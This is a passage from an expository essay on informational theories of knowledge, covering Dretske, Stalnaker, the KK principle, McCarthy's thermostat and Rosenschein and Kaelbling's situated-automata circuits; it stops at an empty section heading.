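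Dretske also thinks that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would separate information from knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, then before you look, you don't know that it is red. He sees no reason to say that you have the information that it is red.

### The shell game

An example from Dretske's book shows the role of *k*. Ana and Ben know that a peanut is under one of four shells. Before Ben arrived, Ana looked under shells 1 and 2, found them empty and put them back. They now both see that shell 3 is empty.

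For Ana, the probability that the peanut is under shell 4 rises from 1/2 to 1, so the empty shell carries the information that the peanut is there. For Ben, it rises only from 1/4 to 1/3, so the same signal doesn't carry that information for him. Both learn that the peanut isn't under shell 3, but Ana gains 1 bit because her two possibilities become one, while Ben gains log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, because his four become three.

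Existing knowledge can also prevent a signal from being informative. In an example from Jaeger (2004), Jenny has her own pattern of knocks. If you saw her walking up to the front door and I did not, her knocks may inform me that she has arrived, but they carry no such information for you, because the probability that she had arrived was already 1 given what you knew.

### Knowledge as belief caused by information

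Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. The definition covers perceptual knowledge of particular things, such as seeing that this animal is a dog. He restricts it to facts that could have been otherwise, because a necessary truth has a probability of 1 whatever the signal.

Dretske holds that information, though abstract, can cause a belief. It does so when the feature of a signal that carries the information causes the belief. In his example, your friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern causes you to believe that he is at the door, the information that he is there causes your belief. The knocking also frightens a fly, but the information doesn't cause the fright, because any knocking of the same loudness would have had that effect. If you would have believed that it was your friend whatever the pattern,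 you don't know that he is there, since someone else could have been knocking.

Philosophers had usually held that knowledge requires justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be both true and justified without being knowledge. Suppose a sprinkler wets Ana's window on a dry but windy day. She reasonably believes that it is raining and infers that it is raining or windy. Her conclusion is true and justified, but she doesn't know it, because she inferred it from a falsehood. Dretske's theory explains her lack of knowledge as a lack of information. Someone can be justified in believing something false but can't have the information that it is true. Since it wasn't raining, the drops didn't carry the information that it was. They didn't carry the information that it was raining or windy either, because sprinklers also wet windows on still, dry days.

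The theory has a similar implication for lotteries. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket holder can be almost certain of losing, and 999,999 of them will be right. But none of them knows it before the draw. If a high enough probability amounted to knowledge, all the losers would know in advance that they would lose. On Dretske's account, none of them has the information that they will lose, because each ticket still has a small chance of winning.

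The knower also doesn't have to be able to defend her belief. She can see that a wall is blue without having checked that the lighting is normal, as long as it is normal. Philosophers call this position externalism, because some of the conditions for knowledge lie outside what the knower is aware of. Dretske wanted his theory to allow that frogs, rats and his dog might know things, even though they don't give reasons. He also holds that a gullible man who would believe you if you told him there were three elephants in your garden still knows they are there if he sees them.

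The most direct objection to this part of the theory is that it leaves out something a knower needs. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) argues that the account is inadequate and that nobody can tighten it without bringing back some theory of justification, which Dretske had meant to avoid. In one of Dretske's own later examples, a meter is perfectly reliable for values below 100 and erratic above. A user who doesn't know this reads "84" and believes it. The meter would not have read 84 unless the value was 84, so the reading seems to carry the information. Yet the user would have been just as ready to believe a reading of 104. People who deny that she knows the value think knowledge requires more of her or her method than the right connection on this one occasion.

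### From many contents to one

A signal carries far more information than any single belief contains. If it carries the information that a thing is a square, it also carries the information that the thing is a rectangle and a parallelogram, and that it isn't a circle. Dretske calls this further information nested in the information that the thing is a square. But Ana may believe that something is a square and have no opinion about whether it is a parallelogram. An informational account of belief has to explain how just one of these pieces of information becomes the content of her belief.

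Dretske's explanation depends on how a state encodes information. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple, along with its colour, its size and what lies beside it. The sentence "That is an apple" carries the first of these without the others. Dretske calls the photograph's coding analog and the sentence's coding digital. A state carries the information that *s* is F in digital form when everything else it conveys about *s* is already nested in *s*'s being F. This most specific piece of information is the state's content. If a state carries the information that something is a square in digital form, its content is that the thing is a square, even though the state also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

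Sensory experience is analog in this sense. If you glance around a well-lit room and see 28 people, all in plain view, your experience contains the information that there are 28, even if you haven't counted and don't believe it. A child of two may see a daisy as well as a botanist does without recognising it as a daisy. To form a belief, a creature has to select one piece of information and discard the rest. Similarly, a computer program that recognises the letter A has to discard differences in size, slant and colour and produce the same internal state for every A.

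Adults teach a child to recognise birds by showing her many birds and many other things and correcting her mistakes, until a particular structure in her brain responds to the information that something is a bird. Dretske identifies that type of structure with her concept of a bird. Its content is the information it developed to carry, even when an aeroplane later triggers it, and this is how he explains how she can falsely believe that the aeroplane is a bird.

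Laws of nature create a further difficulty. Every sample of water contains oxygen, so every signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. This raises the question of why a child who learns to recognise water acquires the concept of water and not the concept of oxygen. Dretske suggests testing her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. If she doesn't respond to them, then the features of the signal that cause her response are those that carry information about water. No such test is possible where a law makes two properties inseparable, because no signal can carry information about one without the other. Dretske admits that information is then less fine-grained than belief.

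Unlike the interpretivists, Dretske thus holds that a belief gets its content from the information that shaped the structure during learning. He contrasts this with Dennett's view, in an early book from 1969, that an internal structure ultimately gets its content from the appropriate behaviour it produces. On Dretske's account, Ana's belief would be about rain even if she never reached for an umbrella.

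### The circle in the definition

The most obvious objection is that Dretske's account is circular. He defines knowledge in terms of information, but his definition of information includes *k*, what the receiver already knows. He had himself made this objection to an earlier theory, in which Kenneth Sayre used information to explain recognition.

In reply, Dretske points out that one can apply the definition again to whatever *k* contains. In his chess example, you know that your opponent's knight could have moved to only two squares, because her own pieces occupy the others. When you learn that it is not on one of the two, you get the information that it is on the other. You know about those other pieces from earlier signals, whose content depended on a smaller *k*. Dretske thinks this eventually leads back to signals whose content doesn't depend on any earlier knowledge.

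*Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* suggests removing *k* from the shell game by replacing the receiver's knowledge with the earlier signals themselves. The signals from lifting shells 1, 2 and 3 would then together carry the information that the peanut is under shell 4, no matter who is watching. The information would be as objective as the position of the peanut, and Ana and Ben would differ in how much of it reached them, since Ana received all three signals and Ben only one.

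This reply removes the circle provided that the series has a beginning, which requires some signals that carry information to a receiver who knows nothing. Dretske accepts that the less a creature knows, the more information its signals must carry for it to learn. Removing *k* altogether would also cause a problem for psychology. In a 1983 commentary that Chater quotes, the psychologist Ralph Haber blamed the failure of information theory in his field on its inability to take account of what people already know. A reader of English and someone who has never seen the alphabet receive the same letters but process them very differently.

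### Whether the probability is ever 1

Other critics thought that Dretske required too much. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, considers a Geiger counter whose click is supposed to carry the information that a source has emitted an alpha ray. Physicists expect any real counter to miss some particles and to click when there are none, so the probability of an emission, given a click, is below 1. By Dretske's definition, the click then carries no information that there was an emission, which Suppes finds absurd.

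Measurements of continuous quantities raise the same problem. Dretske had written that an attendant who consults a boiler's gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replies that the attendant could know at most the reading. Since the eighteenth century, scientists have developed a theory of the errors that remain after they remove every cause they can identify. They report a standard error with each result because they expect such errors to persist.

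Suppes also rejects two of Dretske's reasons for demanding a probability of 1. He accepts that a signal might support each of two claims better than it supports both together, because we are rightly more doubtful of a conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises. He also accepts that information may fade along a chain of copies, because people expect copying to introduce errors and plan for them.

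Dretske defends his account by arguing that probabilities always presuppose a background. The needle of a voltmeter shows the voltage only if its spring keeps its tension, its leads keep their resistance and nobody tampers with it. An engineer who calls the voltmeter noiseless takes these conditions, which Dretske calls channel conditions, as fixed. If she counted every logical possibility of failure, no instrument would transmit anything. Dretske compares information to emptiness. A refrigerator with no food in it is empty even though it contains air, because air does not count. Whether an instrument is noiseless likewise depends on which possibilities of failure count.

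In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske adds that the channel conditions must actually hold but need not be certain to hold. If an instrument's new batteries work, it doesn't matter that new batteries are occasionally defective. Someone might have put a hallucinogenic drug in Dretske's coffee, but since nobody did, his view of some bananas still carries the information that they are bananas.

This answers the sceptic who worries about faulty springs and drugged coffee. It is less convincing as an answer to Suppes, because the measurement errors he describes remain even when the instrument works perfectly and its surroundings are fixed. Dretske could say that a reading of 72°F carries only the information that the temperature is between 70.5 and 73.5 degrees. But if the standard error is half a degree and errors follow the usual bell curve, the temperature will be in that range only about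 99.7% of the time, and no finite range brings the probability to 1. Dretske would have to dismiss the remaining 0.3% as irrelevant, which looks much like using the threshold he had called arbitrary. In his later essay, he concedes that non-sceptics feel pulled both ways. It seems harsh to deny that an employer knows who lost the draw when the memo is 99% reliable, yet nobody knows that a ball from a bag is black just because 99 of the 100 balls in it are.

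### Who decides which alternatives count

Dretske and others call possible failures of the channel conditions irrelevant alternatives. Goldman (1976) gave the best-known case of an alternative that becomes relevant. Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn in good light and identifies it as a barn. Most people would say that he knows it is one. But if, unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road, most people hesitate to say that he knows, although he is looking at a real barn and nothing about him has changed. In Dretske's terms, the façades make it possible for Henry to have the same experience without a barn, so his experience no longer carries the information that it is a barn. A further question is how near the façades must be to have this effect, since they might be in the next field, the next county or another country.

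The office that protects Barbara raises the same issue. Suppose the memo names a third employee, Nancy. The employees never write "Nancy" unless the draw picks her, so in 1981 Dretske held that the memo carries the full information that she was picked. Someone who thinks a source must be reliable in general will count the misleading memos about Herman against it. A sceptic will count everything that could ever produce a false belief, and conclude that nobody knows anything. In his later essay Dretske describes this as a choice and declines to make it there. He writes that communication theory is a tool for expressing solutions to philosophical problems, and that one has to reach them by other means.

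Chater drew the stronger conclusion that nobody can say what information a signal carries without first choosing an idealisation, meaning a set of possible states and the constraints between them. He argues that one can move Dretske's boundary between perception and belief almost at will by varying the idealisation. Neurophysiologists calculate how many bits a single neuron transmits, and Rathkopf (2017), in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, argues that these quantities also have a relativistic character.

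Dretske admitted in 1983 that the choice of channel conditions has an arbitrary or pragmatic element. He thought this was no objection, because our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same element. This defence is reasonable for a theory of knowledge, but more awkward for a theory of content that is supposed to do without interpreters. If what Ana's state is about depends on which possibilities we choose to ignore, then the content of her belief depends partly on someone's point of view. To avoid this, Dretske would need the facts about Ana and her surroundings to determine the channel conditions by themselves.

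### Counterfactuals in place of probabilities

Dretske assumed that the probabilities in his definition were objective, but Barry Loewer argued in another of the 1983 commentaries that no existing theory of probability would suit the definition. If a probability is a long-run frequency, a value of 1 still allows occasional exceptions. If it is someone's degree of belief, information depends on opinion. A third theory treats probability as a propensity, or tendency of one event to produce another. Dretske's definition uses the probability of rain given the drumming on the roof, but the drumming has no tendency to produce rain.

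In 2006 the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed an account of information that uses neither probabilities nor *k*. On their account, one event carries information about another if the first would not have happened without the second. The drumming carries the information that it is raining if the conditional "if it had not been raining, there would have been no drumming" is true. They exclude conditionals that are true only because the "if" clause is impossible, as when it supposes that a truth of arithmetic is false. Otherwise every event would carry information about every necessary truth.

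This version is less demanding than Dretske's. It requires only that the drumming would not have occurred this time without rain, not that it could never occur without rain, so a Geiger counter that sometimes clicks for no reason can still carry information. Cohen and Meskin regard this as an advantage. But their test seems too strict in some cases. Suppose a thermometer reads 70°F because the room is at 70°F, and an angel who did nothing would have moved the reading to 70°F if the room had been colder. The reading would have been the same in a colder room, so by their test it carries no information about the temperature.

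The counterfactual account also gives up the xerox principle, because counterfactual conditionals are not transitive. Suppose the employees wrote "Herman" only because Herman lost the draw, and he could not have lost if he had stayed at home. But if he had stayed at home, they would have put his name on the memo anyway, since he would not have been there to object. The memo then carries the information that he lost the draw, and his losing carries the information that he was at work, but the memo does not carry the information that he was at work.

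Andrea Scarantino defends Dretske's definition against this proposal with the shell game. When Ana sees that shell 3 is empty, she surely receives the information that the peanut is under shell 4. On the counterfactual account, she receives it only if shell 3 would not have been empty had the peanut been elsewhere. But the peanut might have been under shell 1, in which case shell 3 would still have been empty. Cohen and Meskin can deny this and say that Ana and Ben both receive the information, but that only Ana gains knowledge, because she had already received information from the first two shells. Scarantino objects that they have not said what would make the conditional true or false, or how anyone could find out.

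It is also uncertain whether the account keeps the receiver's point of view out. On David Lewis's standard theory, the conditional about the drumming is true if, of the worlds where it isn't raining, those most like ours have no drumming. Lewis wrote that the respects in which worlds must be alike vary with context and interest. Cohen and Meskin acknowledge the difficulty but think there may still be a fact about which conditionals are true, however much our judgements of them shift.

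## From 1984: Stalnaker joins information to possible worlds

Dretske left action out of his account of what gives a belief its content. Stalnaker (1984) included both action and information in his account in *Inquiry*, a book about how people form and revise beliefs. On this "causal-pragmatic" account, a belief disposes its owner to act in certain ways and, under good conditions, carries information about the world. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking aspects of belief. Stalnaker argues that both support treating a belief's content as a set of possible worlds.

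### Acting on beliefs and desires

The forward-looking half defines belief and desire together. To desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that would probably bring p about if one's beliefs were true. To believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would probably satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. If Ana wants to stay dry, she tends to do what would keep her dry if her beliefs were true. If she believes it is raining, she tends to do what would get her what she wants if it were raining and her other beliefs were true.

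Each definition mentions the other state, so an interpreter has to find a whole set of beliefs and a whole set of desires that together make sense of what Ana does. Far too many combinations do. Watching her on several mornings might rule out the combination in which she is sure the day will be dry and likes to be seen with an umbrella, but a combination of mirror-image beliefs and desires fits what she does every morning. In both columns below, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 8 whatever the weather.

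| | Ordinary interpretation | Mirror interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain when the roof is drumming | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Credence in rain when the roof is silent | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Utility of walking without an umbrella in the rain | 0 | 10 |
| Utility of walking without an umbrella on a dry day | 10 | 0 |
| Expected utility of leaving the umbrella when the roof is drumming | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of leaving the umbrella when the roof is silent | 9 | 9 |

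Both interpretations predict that Ana takes the umbrella when the roof is drumming, because 8 is more than 1, and leaves it when the roof is silent, because 9 is more than 8. An option's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each world, each multiplied by Ana's credence in that world. Swapping the wet worlds with the dry ones in both lists changes only the order in which the terms are added.

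An interpretation that isn't a perfect mirror image can also fit Ana's choices, for example one that doubles her credence in some worlds relative to the others and halves the utility of every option in those worlds. Asking her about the weather doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because her answer is another action, which the interpreter can explain by adjusting her supposed desire to tell the truth. Stalnaker later made the general point that one can rationalise just about any beliefs by adjusting the desires, and vice versa.

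*Three Views of Language & the Mind* (Speaks 2003) discusses another example from Stalnaker's *Inquiry*. Mary is angry with her neighbour Fred and wants him to suffer, so she plays her cello badly at three in the morning. If we replace Fred with Albert in all her beliefs and desires, she wants Albert to suffer and believes that he will if she plays at that hour. These attitudes have the same structure as the originals and lead to the same actions, even if Mary has never met anyone called Albert.

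Lewis accepted that behaviour leaves belief undetermined in this way. Van Rooy (1997), in *Attitudes and Changing Contexts*, quotes his 1986 remark that "fit is too easy". Van Rooy also uses Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different liquid, XYZ, fills its lakes and taps. A thirsty man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth ask for "water" in the same way. If their dispositions to act were all that determined what they were thinking about, nothing would make the first man's thought a thought about H₂O rather than XYZ.

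### Adding indication

The backward-looking half connects the state to its causes. Stalnaker says that a state indicates p when, under optimal conditions, the agent is in that state only if p, and is in it because of p or something that entails p. The cause can therefore be more specific than the content. Heavy rain may put Ana in her state, but the state can still indicate simply that it is raining.

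Hearing the roof drum puts Ana in a certain state. When her hearing works and nothing is imitating the sound of rain, she is in that state only if it is raining. The state therefore indicates rain, so the mirror interpretation, which treats it as confidence in dry weather, is wrong. Once her beliefs are settled, her choices are good evidence of her desires. Similarly, Mary's beliefs are about Fred because they depend causally on him and not on Albert. If a sprinkler fools Ana, conditions aren't optimal, but her state keeps the content it has under optimal conditions, so her belief is false.

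Dretske had tied the content of a belief to a period of learning. Stalnaker instead defines it by what would put the agent in the belief state under optimal conditions, so his definition can also cover a belief that someone forms only once.

Indication isn't enough for belief either. In Stalnaker's example, the states of a bald head shiny enough to reflect its surroundings indicate something about those surroundings. Speaks adds that the temperature of a pavement indicates the temperature of the air above it. These states aren't beliefs, because they don't dispose the man or the pavement to act on what they indicate.

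### What makes conditions optimal

Optimal conditions have to exclude whatever would lead Ana to a false belief. But Stalnaker can't define them as the conditions in which her beliefs are true, because he uses them to explain what her beliefs are about. Speaks points out that even excluding illusions may be circular, since it is natural to think of an illusion as an experience that misrepresents the world. Stanley quotes Barry Loewer's 1987 requirement that an informational account specify its conditions without mentioning other beliefs or meanings. For Ana's rain state, one could list undamaged ears, a sober brain and the absence of sprinklers, without mentioning any belief. But whoever writes the list chooses the items by asking what would mislead her about rain, and so must already know that the state is about rain.

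Speaks's further objection, the conjunction problem, applies even if the list is complete. Under optimal conditions, Ana is in her rain state because it is raining and her ears are working, since the rain would not have had this effect if she were deaf. By Stalnaker's definition, the state therefore indicates that it is raining and that her ears are working. On his account, anyone who believes a conjunction also believes each half, so whenever Ana hears that it is raining, she must also believe that her ears are working. But surely someone can believe that there is a fire engine ahead without believing anything about his retinal nerves.

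Stalnaker could treat the working ears as background, as Dretske treated the spring in his voltmeter. Speaks replies that people sometimes believe that their senses are working properly, and that the account could no longer explain those beliefs. The reply is less damaging if the background can differ from one state to another. For example, a hearing test may lead Ana to believe that her ears are working, and the background for that belief would include the condition of the test equipment. Stalnaker would then need a rule that assigns a background to each state without relying on the state's content.

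Some beliefs can't be true under optimal conditions. Suppose Ana has a fever and believes, correctly, that conditions are not optimal. Her state indicates this only if, under optimal conditions, she would be in that state because conditions were not optimal, which is impossible. Speaks also describes someone who believes that his brain consists entirely of silicon. If that belief is a state of ordinary brain tissue, there is no world in which he is in the state and the belief is true. Stalnaker could say that such beliefs get their content from simpler ones, about silicon and about brains. But he would then have to explain how those contents combine, and indication doesn't explain that.

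### From indication to sets of worlds

Stalnaker argued that the account supports the possible-worlds model of content. If p and q are true in exactly the same worlds, an agent who is in a state only if p is true is also in it only if q is true, so the state seems to indicate both or neither. The forward-looking half of the account has the same implication, since deliberation requires an agent to distinguish possible outcomes but not to represent them in any particular form.

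The argument from indication has a weak point. The definition also requires the agent to be in the state *because* of p, and explanations can distinguish between propositions that are true in the same worlds. Suppose a machine counts a figure's corners and lights up when it finds three. It lights up because the figure has three angles, not because it has three sides, even though no closed figure with straight sides could have one without the other.

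Ordinary names also cause trouble for the model. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, and Stalnaker holds that a name contributes only the thing it names to the content of a sentence. On this view, "Hesperus is seen in the morning sky" and "Phosphorus is seen in the morning sky" have the same content, though someone might believe what the first expresses and not what the second does. In his paper "Assertion" (1978), Stalnaker replied that speakers can use sentences with the same content to assert different propositions. He gave separate replies about mathematics and deduction, where the model implies that every believer is a perfect logician. Stanley reports that Stalnaker thought such examples would have refuted the model if he had proposed it merely to systematise intuitions. But Stalnaker also had an argument for the model, so he wrote that "the proper response is not so clear".

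### Lewis, Field and the language of thought

Like the interpretivists, Stalnaker ascribes beliefs and desires together, on the assumption that people act in ways they believe will serve their desires. Lewis called this conception of an agent constitutive rationality. Stalnaker also agrees that no single part of Ana's brain has to be her belief about the rain. He disagrees with Lewis about what one must add to rule out perverse interpretations.

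Putnam argued that any consistent theory comes out true if its words can be given any meanings. In a 1984 paper, Lewis replied that a correct interpretation assigns fairly natural properties to the words, rather than gerrymandered ones such as being either a cat or a left shoe. Stalnaker objects that this restricts the interpretation of words, whereas Lewis himself denied that having beliefs requires sentences in the head. An interpreter who starts from Ana's behaviour has no words to interpret. One could instead require that some theory about natural properties be able to express her whole belief state, but the mirror interpretation would pass that test, because being dry is as natural a property as being wet.

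Lewis's principle of charity does better, because it would be unreasonable for Ana to conclude from the drumming that the day is dry. Stalnaker notes that Lewis also said people's beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true and change with what they perceive. If these links between beliefs and surroundings help determine content, constitutive rationality already includes causal constraints. The two accounts will usually agree about Ana, but they disagree when two believers receive the same evidence from different surroundings, as on Earth and Twin Earth.

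Lewis wanted a "narrow" content that such doubles share. He thought it clear that even Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance, would share some beliefs with us. But he conceded that duplicates are guaranteed to share narrow content only if they live under the same laws of nature and belong to the same kind, because content depends on the causal role that a brain state typically plays in that kind. Stalnaker replies that if a believer's kind matters, there is little reason to exclude the rest of his surroundings. He would credit Swampman with beliefs by courtesy, because Swampman resembles us, and those beliefs would be about water.

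*Inquiry* also criticises the philosopher Hartry Field, who explained the contents of beliefs by the meanings of expressions in a language of thought. That approach allows finer distinctions than sets of worlds do, since a brain might contain one expression for Hesperus and another for Phosphorus. In Stanley's view, it also makes the ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs depend on a difficult empirical hypothesis about the brain. Field (1986) reviewed the book in *Robert Stalnaker, Inquiry*, and praised it as "interesting, well argued, and highly readable". He described its goal as laying the groundwork for a theory of how people form, test and revise beliefs. He also defended his own account against Stalnaker's criticisms, and Stanley finds him persuasive on some of them.

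An example from Lewis, which Stalnaker discusses, helps explain why neither wanted to start from inner sentences. If the sentence "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" is written on a sheet of paper, one can cut it out and have a scrap with exactly that content. But any scrap of a map that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy also shows other things. Stalnaker wants an account that works whether the brain is more like the page or the map, so he applies causal constraints to beliefs and intentions first and explains the reference of words afterwards.

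He thinks Lewis's 1984 theory also fails here because it uses a person's total theory to interpret each of her words. A change in one opinion would therefore alter the content of nearly everything she says, and two people who disagreed about anything would disagree about almost everything. By contrast, swapping the labels for Collingwood and Fitzroy on a map leaves most of what the map represents unchanged.

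### Knowing that one knows

Optimal conditions also suggest a definition of knowledge. Let N be the set of worlds in which conditions are normal, and let *w* be a world in N. An agent knows p in *w* if and only if p is true in every world in N where she is in the same state as in *w*. For example, Ana knows that it is raining if it is raining in every normal world where she is in her present state.

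It follows that if she knows something, she knows that she knows it. Philosophers call this the KK principle, and it is the one that Hintikka accepted and Timothy Williamson rejects. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that Ana knows p in *w*.
2. Take any world *v* in N where her state is the same as in *w*.
3. If her state in some world in N is the same as in *v*, it is also the same as in *w*. So by step 1, p is true in that world.
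4. Ana therefore knows p in *v*. Since *v* could be any normal world where her state is the same as in *w*, she knows p in all of them. By the definition, she knows in *w* that she knows p.

The same reasoning shows that if she doesn't know p in a normal world, she knows that she doesn't. This was absurd as a general principle because it implied that nobody can wrongly believe that she knows something, but here it applies only in normal worlds. If a sprinkler fools Ana, her world is not in N, but her state is one that occurs in normal worlds only when it is raining and she knows it. She therefore falsely believes both that it is raining and that she knows it.

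Williamson's example of the 20-metre tree, whose height Ana can judge only to within a metre, also yields a proof that KK leads to a contradiction. Suppose heights come in whole metres. Ana knows that the tree is under 22 metres. She also knows the limits of her eyesight, so she knows that if the tree were 21 metres tall, she would not know it was under 22. Therefore, if she knows it is under 22, it must be under 21. By KK, she knows that she knows it is under 22, so she can work out that it is under 21. She can then work out in the same way that it is under 20. But the tree is 20 metres tall, so she would know something false, which is impossible.

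Stalnaker can't escape by denying that Ana draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows, because his account makes knowledge include all its consequences. He and others have instead defended KK with theories of knowledge based on normality. Daniel Greco did so in "Could KK Be OK?" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2014), and Stalnaker in a chapter of *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Skepticism* (2015). On Greco's theory, someone in a total cognitive state C knows p if conditions are normal and, normally, if she is in C, then p.

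A theory of this kind can reject Williamson's premise about the limits of Ana's eyesight. Suppose the tree looks 20 metres tall to her. If N contains all the worlds where her error is at most one metre, she knows that the tree is under 22 metres tall even if it is really 21. But N may instead vary from world to world. For example, the normal worlds might be those where her error is at most one metre larger than her actual error.

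| Real height of the tree | Heights she can't rule out if N is fixed | Heights she can't rule out if N varies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 19 to 21 | 19 to 21 |
| 21 metres | 19 to 21 | 18 to 22 |

If the tree is 20 metres tall, she knows on both versions that it is under 22. With a varying N, however, she would not know this if the tree were 21 metres tall, and for all she knows it is that tall. So she knows that it is under 22 without knowing that she knows it. The proof of KK fails at step 3, because some worlds that are normal relative to *v* are not normal relative to *w*.

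The defence of KK therefore depends on whether what counts as normal varies among the normal worlds. Van Rooy holds that the conditions that fix a word's content are contingent, since Twin Earth has different ones. That doesn't undermine the proof by itself, because worlds as remote as Twin Earth may not belong to N. The proof works if the same worlds count as normal relative to every normal world where Ana is in the same state, but this may not hold. Suppose Henry sees a real barn in a district without façades. The worlds that are normal for him may include one where film crews often put up façades nearby but have not yet put any on his road. In that world, seeing a façade would not be unusual.

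A fixed N also requires a sharp boundary between normal and abnormal errors. If an error of one metre is normal and a slightly larger one is not, Ana can know that the tree is under a certain height even though the same impression would have misled her if the tree had been slightly taller. Williamson thinks that knowledge needs a margin of safety against such errors. His critics reply that this premise depends either on an implausible idea of safety or on the kind of reasoning behind the sorites paradox, which concludes that removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into something else. *Are we luminous?* defends the premise against both objections. In KK's favour, it would explain why it sounds so odd to say "It is raining, but I may not know that it is."

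Williamson's argument about KK is part of a wider attack on luminosity. A mental state is luminous if, roughly, anyone in it is in a position to know that she is (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*). If KK is true, knowledge is luminous. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the argument from margins of error may work against the luminosity of knowledge but does not carry over straightforwardly to belief. Belief has a related feature in Stalnaker's model, where believing p means being in a state that occurs in N only when p is true. If N is fixed, anyone who believes p also believes that she believes it, even when conditions are abnormal.

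The proof of KK needs only a set of normal worlds and a state that Ana is in. She does not have to reflect on herself or have a concept of knowledge. A thermometer whose reading is correct in every normal world would also meet the definition, so it would know the temperature, know that it knows it, and so on without end. Anyone who thinks it takes self-reflection to know that one knows will count this against the definition. Stalnaker does not have to say that the thermometer believes anything, because on his account belief also requires desires and a disposition to act on them.

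## 1985 to 1997: knowledge in machines without stored sentences

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat has beliefs, partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. Philosophers usually count it against a theory of knowledge if it implies that a thermometer knows the temperature, but McCarthy was happy to accept conclusions of this kind.

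McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, along with the goal that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. When the philosopher John Searle asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy listed the same three. Searle calls this his all-time favourite exaggerated claim for the computer, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints.

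McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a simple thermostat, but he had more complicated machines in mind. Even an engineer who has a program's complete listing usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and simulating the program may be far too slow. If a system that shares one computer among many users refuses to run someone's program, the engineer can ask whether the system believes that the program has just run, or that the user has exhausted his quota, and test these guesses without knowing much about the code. McCarthy used the same method on his own heating when it was too hot upstairs. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Both thermostats turned out to be right about the temperature, and the fault was a stuck valve.

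McCarthy's criteria for a good ascription resemble Lewis's constraints on the interpretation of Karl. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include their own obvious consequences. They should come from observation, communication or earlier beliefs, and they should make the machine's behaviour fairly rational given its goals. McCarthy also prefers to ascribe as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour, so a stone that never changes or does anything has none. The machine doesn't have to contain any sentences. We use a sentence in our own language, "The room is too cold", to describe one of the thermostat's states.

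Most of this is interpretivism applied to machines. The exception is the criterion about observation, which assumes that a signal on an input line can be information about the room. In the mid-1980s, computer scientists based a definition of knowledge on that idea.

### Two ways for a machine to know

Researchers in artificial intelligence at the time generally held that a machine knows a fact if its memory contains a sentence of some formal language that expresses the fact, or if it can derive such a sentence from others by logical rules. In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985), Stanley Rosenschein called this the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach and contrasted it with his own situated-automata approach, which analyses knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. On his approach, a machine knows p if p holds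 in every state of the environment compatible with the machine's present internal state.

The rain sensor that switches on a car's wipers contains no sentence about rain, so on the first approach it knows nothing. On Rosenschein's approach, the sensor knows that it is raining if it is in its present state only when it is raining. The analyst uses logic to work out what the sensor knows, but the sensor doesn't have to contain any logic.

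### Circuits that hold no formulas

Rosenschein and his colleague Leslie Kaelbling used this idea to build machines. Their paper *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986) showed that knowledge defined by correlation can satisfy the principles of S5 without any stored formulas. They treated each component of a digital machine as an agent, beginning with the individual gates and delays, and reasoned about how information flows between them. They also introduced Rex, a language for describing machines whose informational properties the designer can prove.

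Wooldridge's survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994) describes two later programs that turn specifications into circuits, RULER for perception and GAPPS for action. In Kaelbling's example, the designer gives RULER three kinds of statement:

- what an input means: whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining
- a standing fact: whenever it is raining, the ground is wet
- how the world changes: if the ground is wet, it stays wet until the sun comes out

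The designer then states what the output should mean, for example that if a certain bit is on, the ground is wet. RULER produces a circuit whose output has that meaning.

It is easy to work out what such a circuit could look like. Suppose the machine has a second input, bit 2, that is on whenever the sun is out. The circuit can then set its output at each step by the rule

output now = bit 1 OR (output one step earlier AND NOT bit 2).

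If bit 1 is on, it is raining, so the ground is wet. If the output was on one step earlier and bit 2 is off, the ground was wet then and the sun has not come out to dry it, so it is still wet. So if the output is initially off, it will be on only when the ground is wet. The machine therefore knows that the ground is wet when the output is on, but it doesn't know that the ground is dry when the output is off, because a sprinkler may have wet it.

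This circuit needs two gates, an inverter and a delay. The facts about rain, sun and wet ground appear in the proof that it works, but not in the circuit itself. GAPPS does the same for action, taking a goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones and producing a circuit that acts accordingly. All the symbolic reasoning happens before the machine is switched on, so the designer can prove how quickly it will respond. However, Wooldridge noted in 1994 that researchers did not yet understand the approach's theoretical limits well.

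### Runs and global states

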